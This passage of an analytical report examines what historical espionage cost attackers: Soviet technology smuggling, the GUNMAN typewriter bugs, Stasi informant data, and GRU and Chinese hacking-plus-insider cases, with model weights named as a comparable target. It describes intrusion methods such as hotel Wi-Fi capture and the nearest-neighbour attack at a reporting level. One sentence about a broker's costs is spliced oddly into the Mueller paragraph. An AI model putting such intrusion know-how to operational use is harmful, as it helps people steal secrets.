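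Part of the premium came from Soviet agencies bidding against one another for the same goods, rather than from the embargo. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry describe how a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee might all try to buy the same IBM computer.

The smugglers' main service was to take the risk. Richard Mueller, a West German, supplied the Soviet Union with computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983, through more than 75 companies in six countries. He met his customers in Moscow, where Western police could not watch. In late 1983 he tried to deliver seven large VAX computers, and Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment in transit. Mueller was then wanted in two countries, but the Soviet officials who placed the order faced little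 or no legal danger. In the attack condition, a broker raises C slightly and lowers L greatly.

The Soviet Union also passed risk to its allies. East European officers faced lighter travel restrictions in the United States than Soviet officers did, and Americans tended to see them as less threatening. Polish intelligence ran William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, and James Harper, an engineer who supplied dozens of documents on missile defence. The travel restrictions were an ordinary security measure, so this case is a closer parallel to a guarded laboratory than the silicon case is. But Poland might have run such agents anyway, because its services often received Soviet economic concessions in return.

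A service could lose more from exposure than the arrested agent or the seized goods. West German police arrested Ronneberger on a train in March 1982, and courts kept him in jail until October. On another occasion they arrested one of his main suppliers, and he soon found a replacement who delivered complicated embargoed goods quickly and without trouble. Wenzel decided that anyone so reliable must be working for Western intelligence. For twelve months his officers set traps for the man and found nothing, which they took as further grounds for suspicion. In the end Wenzel forbade Ronneberger to deal with him, so the Stasi lost a second supplier because of its own suspicion.

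Other obstacles barely slowed the East Germans. In 1985 Ronneberger agreed to pay the Japanese company Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the designs and know-how to make memory chips. Two years later Toshiba, frightened by a scandal over its sales of submarine-related machinery to the Soviet Union, offered to return 95 per cent of the money if the East Germans destroyed the designs. Ronneberger broke copies of the templates and bathed them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, but East Germany kept the originals.

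The best figure for what the controls kept out comes from Soviet requests for Western technology. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, collected these requests from a dozen industries and passed the approved ones to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors fully or partly met about a third of them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense takes this as a strong sign that Western security and export controls were having an effect.

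I think meeting a third of the requests in a year suggests delay more than denial, since the other two thirds stayed on the list. If every unmet request kept a one-in-three chance each year, collectors would meet about 70 per cent of them within three years. The true share was probably lower, because collectors would have got the easy items first. It is also hard to know how many requests they would have met without any controls, because officers have limited time and designers ask for a lot when they aren't charged for it.

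Requests that succeeded could be worth a great deal. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers an estimated five years. Soviet industries reported savings of about 400 million roubles in 1980 from only part of what they had acquired. The Commission kept about 500 million roubles a year in reserve for these purchases, so by these figures the programme may not have paid for itself. The comparison is rough. The Commission cannot have spent the whole reserve with so many requests unmet, and the savings leave out the military value of a better radar, but Soviet managers also tended to inflate the savings they reported.

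The embargo's effect on the Soviet lag in technology is much harder to determine. Thousands of smuggled machines helped to cut the Western lead in microelectronics from between ten and twelve years in the mid-1970s to between four and six in 1985. East Germany was about four and a half years behind West Germany in mass-producing 16-bit processors. The remaining gap may not be due to CoCom alone, because these countries had trouble using even the technology they had. Each 256-kilobit memory chip cost East Germany more than 566 marks to make, when similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. Its factories struggled to keep their production rooms clean and to get supplies on time. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* adds that engineers who study an imported machine without having designed it themselves may be ill prepared to develop it further.

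The Office of the Secretary of Defense ends its study by claiming that the effort had become "more difficult and costly" for the Soviet Union than ever before. The office was arguing for tighter controls, and it offers no trend in prices or losses to support the claim. The study names no author. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told a correspondent that the "graphics and style" might look familiar.

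The findings about displacement and the use of brokers and allies to absorb risk also apply to guarding secrets. The finding about delay applies less well. Soviet industry needed thousands of machines, plus spare parts and people to service them, so customs officers had new shipments they could stop every year, whereas the F-18 documents had to get through only once. Model weights are more like the documents, though a thief also needs many chips to run them.

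### Typewriters in the Moscow embassy

From 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence read text typed on some of the typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow. The embassy enciphered the secrets it sent home and protected its cipher machines carefully, but it took much less care with the typewriters on which secretaries typed the same text before enciphering. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an official history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how the agency discovered the spying in an operation called GUNMAN.

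An IBM Selectric typewriter prints with a small ball that tilts and turns to bring the right character against the ribbon. Metal arms control the movement, and each character has its own combination of arm positions. Soviet technicians replaced six of the arms with versions with a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors in a hollowed-out metal bar picked up the changing magnetic field. A circuit turned it into digital code, stored up to eight characters, and then sent them in a very short radio burst to a nearby listening post.

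The NSA found sixteen of these bugs, thirteen in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. It saw no sign that any American had helped. Soviet officers most likely installed the bugs while the typewriters passed through Soviet customs. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour.

The bug was difficult to develop. NSA analysts had first examined a related device from a foreign embassy, which Crypto Museum identifies as the French one. They concluded that it had taken skilled people, time and money to develop, and that making the components alone required a large modern industry. The typewriter bugs contained a type of memory that NSA engineers had never seen. The Soviet designers also had to keep up with American inspections. They produced five generations of the bug, filtered out the signals that one kind of American detector was built to pick up, and hid the transmissions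 in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations. They could switch the bugs off by remote control when inspectors were in the building.

American security raised the Soviet Union's costs, but mostly the fixed cost of developing the bug. After that, bugging each additional typewriter was cheap, much like reusing a zero-day.

The high fixed cost also helped to expose the operation. The French found a KGB bugging device in January 1983, and the NSA learned of it that August. Its analysts reasoned that a service that had invested so much in a device and used it against a lesser target would surely have used something similar against the United States. The following May, the NSA shipped replacements for the embassy's electronic equipment and took the old equipment home to X-ray. On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch. The last four bugged machines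 had reached Moscow only that January, a year after the French discovery. Either the KGB did not know that the French had found the device, or it thought the risk worth taking.

Cheaper security might have ended the operation much sooner. American technicians examined typewriters in 1978, but the one who X-rayed them checked only the motor and its power supply. The bugs ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged, so he missed them.

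How much the Soviets learned from the bugs is uncertain. The embassy needed about 250 typewriters, so the thirteen bugged ones were roughly one in twenty, and only four of those had arrived before 1982. The bug could not detect the space bar or the hyphen, and Soviet analysts would have had to use probabilities to recover some of the text. But a single typewriter in the right office could have revealed more than all the others combined. The FBI tried to find out who had used each machine but failed, partly because the State Department destroyed its records every two years.

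No Soviet document in Maneki's history confirms that strong ciphers led the Soviet Union to bug the typewriters, though the explanation is plausible. Soviet intelligence had been bugging American diplomats for decades. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador a carving of the Great Seal of the United States with a microphone inside, and it hung in his residence until 1952. The typewriters may simply have been the next opportunity, since they passed through Soviet hands on the way to the embassy.

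Over the same years the Soviet Union was also getting around American ciphers through an insider. John Walker, a former sailor, and his ring sold it secrets from 1968 to 1985 that reportedly helped it decipher more than a million naval messages. Walker had volunteered too, so his case is no better evidence that the ciphers caused the spying. The two operations do show that using one route did not rule out the other. A defender who assumes that a state that cannot break the ciphers must look for a traitor would have missed the typewriters.

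### What the files leave out

Archives can reveal motives that are hard to infer from the operation itself. In July 1985 Ronneberger and a colleague were negotiating to buy 50,000 memory chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which agreed to print an East German maker's name on them. The colleague blurted out that the main purpose was to save face before the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. A measure that made the chips useless in factories might therefore not have discouraged the buyers at all. An outside analyst would have missed this by estimating V from what the chips could do for East German industry.

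The files are incomplete, and somebody chose what outsiders would see. The KGB's archive remains closed. According to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online*, Vassiliev spent two years with its papers and filled 1,115 pages with notes, though his access "was not unfettered". *Alexander Vassiliev*, on The Alger Hiss Story, a website devoted to an American official whom the notebooks help to incriminate, quotes a historian's warning that Vassiliev often copied only the documents that caught his eye. The warning is fair, even if the site has an interest in making it. A complaint like Fitin's may be typical of the file or may reflect a single bad month that Vassiliev happened to record.

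A worse problem for measuring attacker cost is that successful deterrence leaves few records. An officer who sees a laboratory's fence and decides not to attempt a theft may never write a memo. Historians study the operations that took place, so they see the attackers whom security failed to deter. The Soviet shopping lists are a partial exception, because they record what the attacker wanted but had not yet obtained. Even these lists omit anything that a designer assumed nobody could get and so did not request.

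## Statistical studies of lost informants and displaced attacks

Estimating what a spy service loses, on average, when a source stops reporting requires a record of what hundreds of sources delivered and some measure of what it was worth, which single cases from the archives cannot provide. The surviving database of the Stasi's foreign branch records what each source delivered, and Glitz and Meyersson matched it to data on German industry in a study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Other researchers have measured displacement, but among hijackers and burglars rather than spies.

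### What the stolen information was worth

For each of the 189,725 items, Stasi evaluators recorded when it arrived, which informant had sent it, and a few keywords describing it. Glitz and Meyersson sorted the most common keywords into 16 industries, which let them assign about 80 per cent of the items to an industry. Computers and electronics accounted for by far the most items.

They then compared each East German industry with the same industry in West Germany. Their yardstick was total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. West Germany was ahead in most industries, and they wanted to know whether its lead shrank faster after periods in which more stolen information had arrived. In simplified form, they estimated

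change in West Germany's lead over the next three years = ρ × (items received over the past three years ÷ output) + other factors

The other factors include the size of the existing lead and the difference in patent applications, used as a measure of each country's own research. They also include anything that set one industry apart throughout the period, or one year apart across all industries. A negative ρ means spying helped East Germany catch up.

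The published estimate of ρ is −0.052, with output in millions of euros. According to ITIF, a Washington think tank, this means that an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

Glitz and Meyersson also simulated the Cold War without industrial spying and found that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower by its end. A ratio of one third, for example, would have been only 29 per cent without the spies. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return from the spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

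The direction of this result is more secure than its size. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated almost the same ρ, −0.049, but their simulation implied a loss of only about 6 per cent, so the headline figure depends heavily on how the simulation is built. The estimated effect also depends on how the stolen items are scaled. In the published appendix, it falls by about half when Glitz and Meyersson divide the items by each industry's output in 1970 instead of its current output. They find no reliable effect when they divide by the number of workers or use the plain number of items.

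One of Glitz and Meyersson's checks is more reassuring. They repeated the exercise with 18 other developed countries, none of which received the Stasi's material, and found no link between the amount of spying and West Germany's lead over those countries. Such a link might have appeared if busy West German industries simply produced more secrets to steal.

The spying returned many times what it cost. The last head of the Stasi's foreign branch told a parliamentary committee that the branch's yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. A return of 10 billion euros would be about a thousand times that. The Stasi's own estimate of the benefit was much lower, a little over 1.5 billion East German marks a year, or about twenty times the budget at the unofficial exchange rate.

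The Stasi's estimate is the more relevant one for the attack condition, because a service acts on the value it expects. Even by that estimate, the programme would still have been worth running if security had made every operation ten times as expensive. The budget may leave out salaries, so the true ratio of value to cost was probably lower, but it would have to be much lower for cost alone to have discouraged the Stasi.

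### When an informant stopped reporting

The regression cannot rule out that the Stasi's choice of targets biased the result. Spying would look more useful than it was if the Stasi sent informants into industries that were about to catch up anyway, and less useful if it sent them into industries that were about to fall behind. Economists handle this problem with an instrument, something that changed the amount of spying for reasons unconnected with the industry's prospects.

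Glitz and Meyersson used two instruments. For one of them, they predicted each industry's inflow from where the Stasi's informants already worked in 1970 and got an estimate of −0.072. The other is more useful for thinking about security because it relies on informants who stopped reporting.

The researchers identified informants who had averaged more than 20 items a year on an industry and then vanished from the database, and estimated how much they would have sent had they continued at the same rate. As expected, industries that lost productive informants in one three-year period yielded less information in the next. If West Germany's lead in those industries then grew in the three years after that, the missing information is a likely reason.

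The estimate with this instrument is −0.120, more than twice the ordinary one. Suppose an informant sends 100 items a year about an industry with an annual output of a billion euros, and then stops. Over three years the Stasi misses 300 items, or 0.3 per million euros of output. East German productivity in that industry ends up about 1.6 per cent lower relative to West Germany's on the ordinary estimate, and 3.6 per cent lower on the instrument's. Losing the informant therefore costs between 16 and 36 million euros of output a year.

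Few informants were that valuable. The database identifies 2,968, and the median informant sent four items in their whole career. The twenty most prolific sent more than a fifth of all items. A defender who removed an informant at random would probably have done the Stasi almost no harm.

An estimate in Glitz and Meyersson's working paper gives no sign that other informants made up for the productive ones the Stasi lost within three years, though the paper does not address this question directly. For every item a year that departed informants would have supplied, the Stasi received about 4.4 fewer items on their industry over the next three years. If nobody had taken over, the expected loss would have been three. Something else may have reduced the inflow at the same time, so the estimate should not be read too exactly. The result fits the paper's account of the Stasi's methods, in which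 officers could not easily move these specialists to another industry.

This is encouraging for a defender only if security can cause such losses, and it probably caused few of these. Glitz and Meyersson do not know why any particular informant stopped, but they think the vast majority left for reasons such as retirement and job loss. Others may have been at risk of discovery, in which case the Stasi would have deactivated them or tried to bring them to East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson think such exposure was rare, given how far the Stasi had penetrated West German industry.

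The instrument also works better if West German counterintelligence did not concentrate on industries that were about to make rapid progress. If it did, West Germany's lead would have grown in those industries anyway, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the growth to the missing spies. Glitz and Meyersson saw no evidence of such targeting.

The estimate measures how much the defender gains when a spy service loses a source, and an arrest could bring a larger or smaller gain than a retirement. An arrest can lead investigators to a courier and other agents, and the service may have to suspend operations while it works out what went wrong. It may also frighten off possible recruits. A retiring informant can usually give notice, giving officers time to prepare a successor. But an arrest can also come after the informant has delivered everything of value, as it did with Fuchs.

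The instrument's estimate is also fragile. Sixteen industries is a small sample for this method, and a test designed for small samples gives a p-value of 0.149, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The ordinary estimate has a p-value of 0.011. When Glitz and Meyersson look at changes over one year instead of three, the sign reverses, which would imply that losing informants helped East Germany. Over five years, the instrument barely predicts the inflow of information, so it cannot produce a usable estimate.

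### The few items that mattered

From 1980 the Stasi graded much of its material from one, "very valuable", to five. It gave the top grade to only 2.8 per cent of the items it graded, and a three to about two thirds. In the 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated a separate effect for each grade. An additional top-grade item narrowed the productivity gap roughly seventy times as much as an average item did in the main regression. They could not detect any effect for the next two grades, which covered nine tenths of the graded items. In the published study, they still conclude that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gain.

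The pattern is imperfect, because items with the second-lowest grade also seemed to help East Germany, and more reliably than those the Stasi called valuable. Perhaps the graders sometimes missed what a factory could use, or the estimates are noisy. Many items also had no grade, and Glitz and Meyersson assigned some of them the average grade of the informant who had sent them.

The result means that the number of documents stolen is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose a company's monitoring stops large transfers and cuts the volume of theft by 90 per cent. If the remaining tenth includes the one process that a competitor could not work out alone, the company has hardly protected itself.

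Volume still has some value to the attacker because a spy service often does not know in advance which items will prove useful. In the last years of the database, items that the Stasi did not grade on the day they arrived took about four months to grade. A service that has to collect a hundred items to find three good ones will find fewer if it can collect only ten. Cutting volume therefore helps most when the thief is searching blindly. It helps least when an informed insider can pick out the best material, or when the thief already knows what to look for, as someone who wants a model's weights does.

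The thief must also be able to use what it steals. Glitz and Meyersson find larger gains in industries where East Germany was close to the West German level. The working paper shows no clear benefit in the quarter of cases where East Germany was furthest behind. So a defender has more to fear from a competitor just behind it than from one that would struggle to build the product even with the plans.

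### What spying did to East Germany's own research

Stolen information seems to have replaced some East German research. Industries that received more of it later applied for fewer patents. In the published appendix, Glitz and Meyersson estimate 0.144 fewer applications for each additional stolen item, with applications and items both measured per million euros of output. An increase in spying of one standard deviation would then mean about 0.2 fewer applications per million euros, compared with an East German average of about 0.3.

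Copying could explain part of this. A factory can hardly patent an American computer it has copied, so applications could fall even if its engineers were working as hard as before. But Macrakis reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files, that East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more and more resources into stealing technology.

If spying does crowd out research, a thief that is cut off will do more of its own research and recover some of what it has lost. In the working paper's simulation, the extra patenting offsets about a quarter of the damage. But a thief that has neglected its laboratories for twenty years may find it hard to restart them. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that something like this happened in 1990, when East German firms lost their sources and had to compete with Western firms that had decades of research experience. They leave open how much this contributed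 to the East German economy's weak performance after unification.

### From hijackings to kidnappings

None of this shows what spies do when a security measure blocks their usual route. Most statistical studies of such displacement cover terrorism and ordinary crime, where attacks are visible enough to be counted.

American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings of American planes over the next three years. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with three other policies, including tougher American laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and judged the detectors the most successful.

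That judgement looks less favourable once one counts other kinds of attack. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, and looked for shifts when a new policy began. After airports installed the metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

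The metal detectors may have reduced harm even if other attacks replaced hijackings one for one. A hijacking can endanger a hundred passengers and a kidnapping only one person, although an assassination is more likely to kill its target. The timing is also weak evidence of cause, since any other event that encouraged kidnappings in early 1973 would produce the same pattern.

Some hijackers had no other kind of attack in mind. Someone who hijacks a plane to get to another country, for example, has no use for a kidnapping. *Testing a rational choice model* covers hijackers with different motives, and its statistical analysis also links metal detectors and police at checkpoints to fewer new hijacking attempts.

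Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack were complements, rising and falling together. Attacks on diplomats, for example, declined along with hijackings after the detectors arrived. Routes into a company could be complements too. If a service reads staff email to find out who is in debt or angry with the management, keeping it out of the network will also make recruitment harder. The simple model, in which an attacker switches from the network to an agent, omits this effect and so may overstate displacement.

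### Burglars who give up

Security measures displace ordinary crime less often than many people expect. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras, and found 102 that offered some evidence on displacement. These contained 574 observations, and displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or for targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies that allowed them to compare the sizes of the effects, displacement, where it occurred, was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime.

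These percentages describe what was observed, not the chance that a given burglar will move elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, explains that two reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. Researchers can also miss displacement because they most often check whether crime moved to another location. A burglar who takes up online fraud will not appear in the figures for the next street.

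Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) write that displacement is rarely total, though their review has a low confidence rating in a public map of research evidence. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* found that displacement was also uncommon across 43 studies of measures in medium-sized and large areas.

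According to *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), by EUCPN, a European network of crime-prevention officials, much crime depends on easy opportunities in particular places, such as an industrial estate that empties after closing time. Many offenders who lose the easy target are therefore likely to give up instead of looking for another.

A spy service has less reason than a burglar to give up, because its officers are salaried and have a list of things to obtain. An officer ordered to get the plans of a particular radar also cannot substitute another company's radar, as a burglar can take a television from another house. Displacement to another target may therefore be less common in espionage than in burglary, and displacement to another route to the same target more common. If several companies hold much the same secret, however, the service can move on to the least protected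 one, as a burglar would.

Terrorists are a closer match to spy services in some ways, because they work in organisations, plan ahead and persist for years. But they can often get publicity or hostages through several kinds of attack, so they can switch methods more easily than a spy service, which needs another route to the same secret. Recruiting an agent with access to that secret may take years, and the Stasi's slow recovery from lost informants suggests that this can be a real obstacle.

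Terrorists also generally want people to notice their attacks, so Enders and Sandler could count the kidnappings that replaced hijackings. But when a spy service replaces a blocked intrusion with a well-placed agent, the number of known attacks may fall.

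## What state hackers did when their first route was blocked

Indictments and breach investigations sometimes give the dates on which a spy service tried each route into a target. The dates may show whether hackers sent somebody in person after failing to break into a network. But prosecutors only have to prove that a crime took place, so they seldom need to explain why the spies chose one route over another, and they have little reason to list every failed attempt.

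### Hotel Wi-Fi in Rio

In 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice charged seven officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, with hacking anti-doping agencies, a nuclear company and the international chemical-weapons watchdog. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, the hackers often worked from Russia. If they failed to capture passwords, or the passwords did not open the files they wanted, a team travelled to where the target's staff were and broke into the Wi-Fi those people were using, often in a hotel. The team then passed the access to colleagues in Russia.

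As a general statement, this describes displacement from network attacks to close-access operations, but the dates of the group's best-documented operation fit that pattern less well.

The main target was the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). On 18 July 2016 an investigator it had appointed reported that the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics, and sports bodies then barred 111 Russian athletes from that summer's Games in Rio de Janeiro. The GRU wanted medical records that would make other countries' athletes look like cheats. Two of its officers, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, travelled for the operation.

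| 2016 | Remote work | Work on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10–19 July | hackers begin probing WADA's network (18 July) | Morenets makes a first trip to Rio |
| 4–9 August | fake emails trick several WADA employees into giving up passwords | |
| 13–19 August | hackers attack the website of the US Anti-Doping Agency | Morenets and Serebriakov work in Rio |
| 19 August | | the group captures an Olympic official's login to WADA's medical database |
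| 29 August, 6 September | hackers copy large amounts of WADA data | |

The second trip supports the prosecutors' account. By 9 August the hackers had passwords from several WADA employees, but nothing in the indictment indicates that these passwords opened the medical database. Four days later the two officers were in Rio, and about 15 hours before they left, the hackers had a login that did.

But Morenets had already been to Rio in July, arriving eight days before the first recorded probe of WADA's network, so failed phishing in August cannot explain that trip. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the charges, *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence*, gives the trouble with passwords only as the "likely" reason for sending the team. The Olympics may have been reason enough, because they brought anti-doping officials from several organisations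 to a few hotels, where the officials logged in to their home systems over shared Wi-Fi. A service with a travelling team would probably have sent it there even if the phishing had gone well.

Security may have limited what the GRU took. WADA's database covered nearly 30,000 athletes, and the stolen login gave access only to the records that official could see. The hackers published records of nearly 250 athletes, some of them altered, but may have taken many more. A smaller theft would still have done little to help WADA, because the GRU wanted to embarrass people and needed only a few well-known names to do so.

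The American agency did better at containing the damage. Its logs recorded 24,227 attempts to break in through its website between 14 and 18 August. On 19 August the hackers turned to the personal email of one of the agency's board members. On 6 September they obtained the login of a senior official who was still in Rio, which gave them access to a mailbox of more than 90,000 messages. Over the next week they tried that login on 33 of the agency's other systems, and every attempt failed. The group was at least partly trying its routes at the same time, since the travelling team was already in Rio during the attack on the website, although the order of events makes it look as if the group moved to a new route as each one closed.

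In Lausanne that September, Morenets and Serebriakov got into a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop through a hotel's Wi-Fi, and from there the group got into the Canadian agency's network. Prosecutors mention no earlier remote attempt on that agency. Within a day, the official noticed a message in the "sent" folder that he or she had not written, with a garbled phone signature. The intruders still kept their access until at least 24 October, when the agency took its network offline.

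### Four officers in The Hague

On 10 April 2018 Morenets, Serebriakov and two other GRU officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), headquartered in The Hague, was then investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain. The four men checked into a hotel next door to the OPCW and rented a car. On 13 April they parked it beside the OPCW's grounds with Wi-Fi interception equipment in the boot and a jacket over the antenna. Dutch military intelligence stopped them soon after they switched the equipment on.

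The equipment they left behind revealed much more than the operation in progress. One item held traces of connections to the Wi-Fi of both Lausanne hotels on the dates of the Canadian break-in, and to a hotel in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. Serebriakov's equipment contained a picture that placed him at the Rio Olympics. Morenets was carrying a receipt for a taxi ride to a Moscow airport from the street behind his unit's headquarters. The team also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, when it planned to move on to a laboratory in Spiez that was analysing the poison.

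In the attack condition, these all count toward L, the loss that follows exposure. The GRU had reused its equipment, much as an intelligence service reuses a zero-day. This kept each trip cheap, but one failure exposed several trips at once. The GRU did not lose the men, who were living in Russia when the charges were made public.

The indictment describes no earlier attempt to hack the OPCW from Russia, so it does not show that the OPCW's security forced the GRU to send a team. It also does not explain how the Dutch service found the team. A target can make remote entry so difficult that officers have to come in person, but it usually needs a government's counterintelligence service to catch them when they do. Without that help, the hackers may simply work from nearby instead of from Moscow.

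### A neighbour's network in Washington

Early in 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers breached an organisation in Washington that worked on Ukraine. The security company Volexity investigated the breach that year and published its account in November 2024. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) summarises that account. Volexity attributed the breach to the group best known as Fancy Bear or APT28, which Western governments identify as part of the GRU.

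The hackers guessed the passwords of three employees at the target organisation by trying common passwords against many accounts. The passwords alone did not get them into the organisation's internet services, which also required a second login check, such as a code from a phone. The office Wi-Fi required only a password, but the hackers were thousands of miles out of range, so they broke into organisations in nearby buildings until they found a computer with both a cable connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled it over the cable and used its adapter to join the target's Wi-Fi.

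Few public cases isolate the effect of one security measure so well. The hackers had working passwords and a target they wanted. When the second check stopped them at one entry point, they used the same passwords at another that had no such check. A change in Moscow's interests or budget cannot explain that switch.

The measure certainly made the attack harder and riskier. The hackers had to break into more than one neighbour, and each break-in gave somebody another chance to notice them. Volexity did not report how much time this added, so the delay could have been days or months.

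The intruders were blocked a second time when Volexity removed them. They were quiet for about a month and then came back through the guest Wi-Fi, which the organisation had believed was separate from its main network. One machine connected the two, and one of the stolen passwords still worked. A month without access may have mattered in 2022, since information about a war goes out of date quickly. But the intruders may have chosen to wait until the investigators relaxed.

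SecurityWeek reported that Volexity told clients the method had the benefits of a close-access operation without the risk that anyone would be "physically identified or detained". TechSpot called it an evolution of the car-boot method from The Hague. The failure in The Hague may have led to the new technique, and the order of events fits, but nobody outside the GRU knows whether its officers reasoned that way. Sending a Russian team to Washington on the eve of an invasion would have looked unwise even if the 2018 operation had gone perfectly.

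The hackers were partly exposed. In April 2024 Microsoft described a tool that it said only this group used, and Volexity recognised the same file names and folders from its investigation two years earlier. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, also lists the use of a Windows zero-day. The group thus lost some secrecy about its tools but no officers, and it had been using the tool Microsoft described since at least 2020.

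The organisation required a second check on the main route into its network but not on another. Attackers can also look for victims who have set up the second check incorrectly. In a two-week campaign reported in July 2026, someone made 81 million login attempts on Microsoft accounts and got into 78 accounts at 64 organisations. At least 23 of those organisations had set up the check incorrectly, according to Expert Insights' *Massive Password Spray Campaign Targeting M365 Accounts With 81 Million Login Attempts* (2026). The security company Huntress traced the activity to an internet provider with data centres in Hong Kong and Wuhan, which does not establish who was behind it. An attacker who will accept any victim can ignore organisations that set up the check properly, but the GRU wanted one particular organisation in Washington and so had to find a way around the check.

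### Hackers and recruits at a French engine maker

Espionage against jet-engine makers is a better case for studying a move from hacking to human agents, because the same Chinese officers used both. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018) charges two intelligence officers from the Jiangsu provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security, along with six hackers and two company employees. Prosecutors allege that from 2010 to 2015 the group broke into the networks of more than a dozen companies, many of them in aerospace. It was particularly interested in a turbofan engine that a French company was developing with an American partner. At the time, a Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine. Security Affairs identifies the French company as Safran.

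At Safran, recruitment came before the first recorded hacking attempt, so the record does not suggest that blocked hacking led to it. In mid-November 2013 a Jiangsu officer met Tian Xi, a product manager at Safran's office in Suzhou, and on 27 November he arranged to hand over malware that evening. He asked Tian three times in December whether the malware was in place. A fake email first appears in the record on 17 January 2014, when Gu Gen, who ran computer security at the same office, told the officer that Safran was warning staff about one, and a colleague confirmed that the hackers had sent it. Eight days later Tian infected a company laptop with a USB drive.

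Safran's warning may have made the officer more impatient with Tian, but it can't have caused him to recruit Tian, because he had done that two months earlier. According to My TechDecisions, the security firm CrowdStrike studied the same group and concluded that its human-intelligence officers and hackers were "working in parallel".

Prosecutors had no need to list failed attacks, so the Jiangsu hackers may have attacked Safran unsuccessfully before November 2013. But a simpler reason for recruiting in Suzhou is that the city is in Jiangsu, the officers' own territory, where they could meet Safran's Chinese employees at a local restaurant with almost no risk of arrest. That would have made recruitment attractive even if Safran's network had been easy to enter.

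The insider route was slow. Tian planted the malware about ten weeks after the first meeting. At an American supplier of parts for the engine, the hackers got malware in by email on 30 May 2012 and were inside a particular server nine days later. The two companies had different defences, so this difference is only weak evidence of how much time a defender might gain by closing the email route.

Gu's role shows that insiders and hackers can help each other, much as Enders and Sandler found that some kinds of terrorist attack rise and fall together. When an infected Safran computer contacted the hackers' infrastructure in February 2014, American officials alerted the French. Safran's French managers then asked Gu to look into it, and Gu told the Chinese officer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to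 Steal*, the group deleted the incriminating domain the same day. Better monitoring would normally have raised q, the chance of exposure, but because Gu was helping with the investigation, he could also warn the spies about what it had detected.

The campaign continued even after the discovery. Seven months later, the same group was targeting a supplier in Oregon, which did not remove the group's malware until May 2015.

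### The arrest of Xu Yanjun

Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch, specialised in recruiting people. He invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China, paid their expenses and a fee, and had local experts question them about the technology he wanted. These visits also gave his colleagues access to the engineers' computers, which they hacked or copied in the hotel rooms while the engineers were at dinner, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Xu also had malware planted at Safran.

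In 2017 Yanjun Xu went after GE Aviation's composite fan blades, which no other company had managed to copy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the operation in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024). A Chinese university official wrote to David Zheng, a GE engineer, on LinkedIn and invited him to lecture. Zheng accepted without telling GE, and before leaving, he copied five restricted training documents to his own computer. In China he met Xu, who was using a false name, and received $3,500. The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate.

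In one of the few documented cases in which a blocked route led directly to an officer's capture, the FBI had invented the block. Xu preferred to have his sources come to China. On the FBI's instructions, Zheng told Xu that he couldn't travel to China and that GE was sending him to Europe in the spring. Xu agreed to meet in Europe instead and asked Zheng to bring his work computer. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018 with $7,000 in cash and blank memory cards. Someone remotely wiped one of the four phones belonging to Xu and his colleague, but investigators recovered documents and messages from the others.

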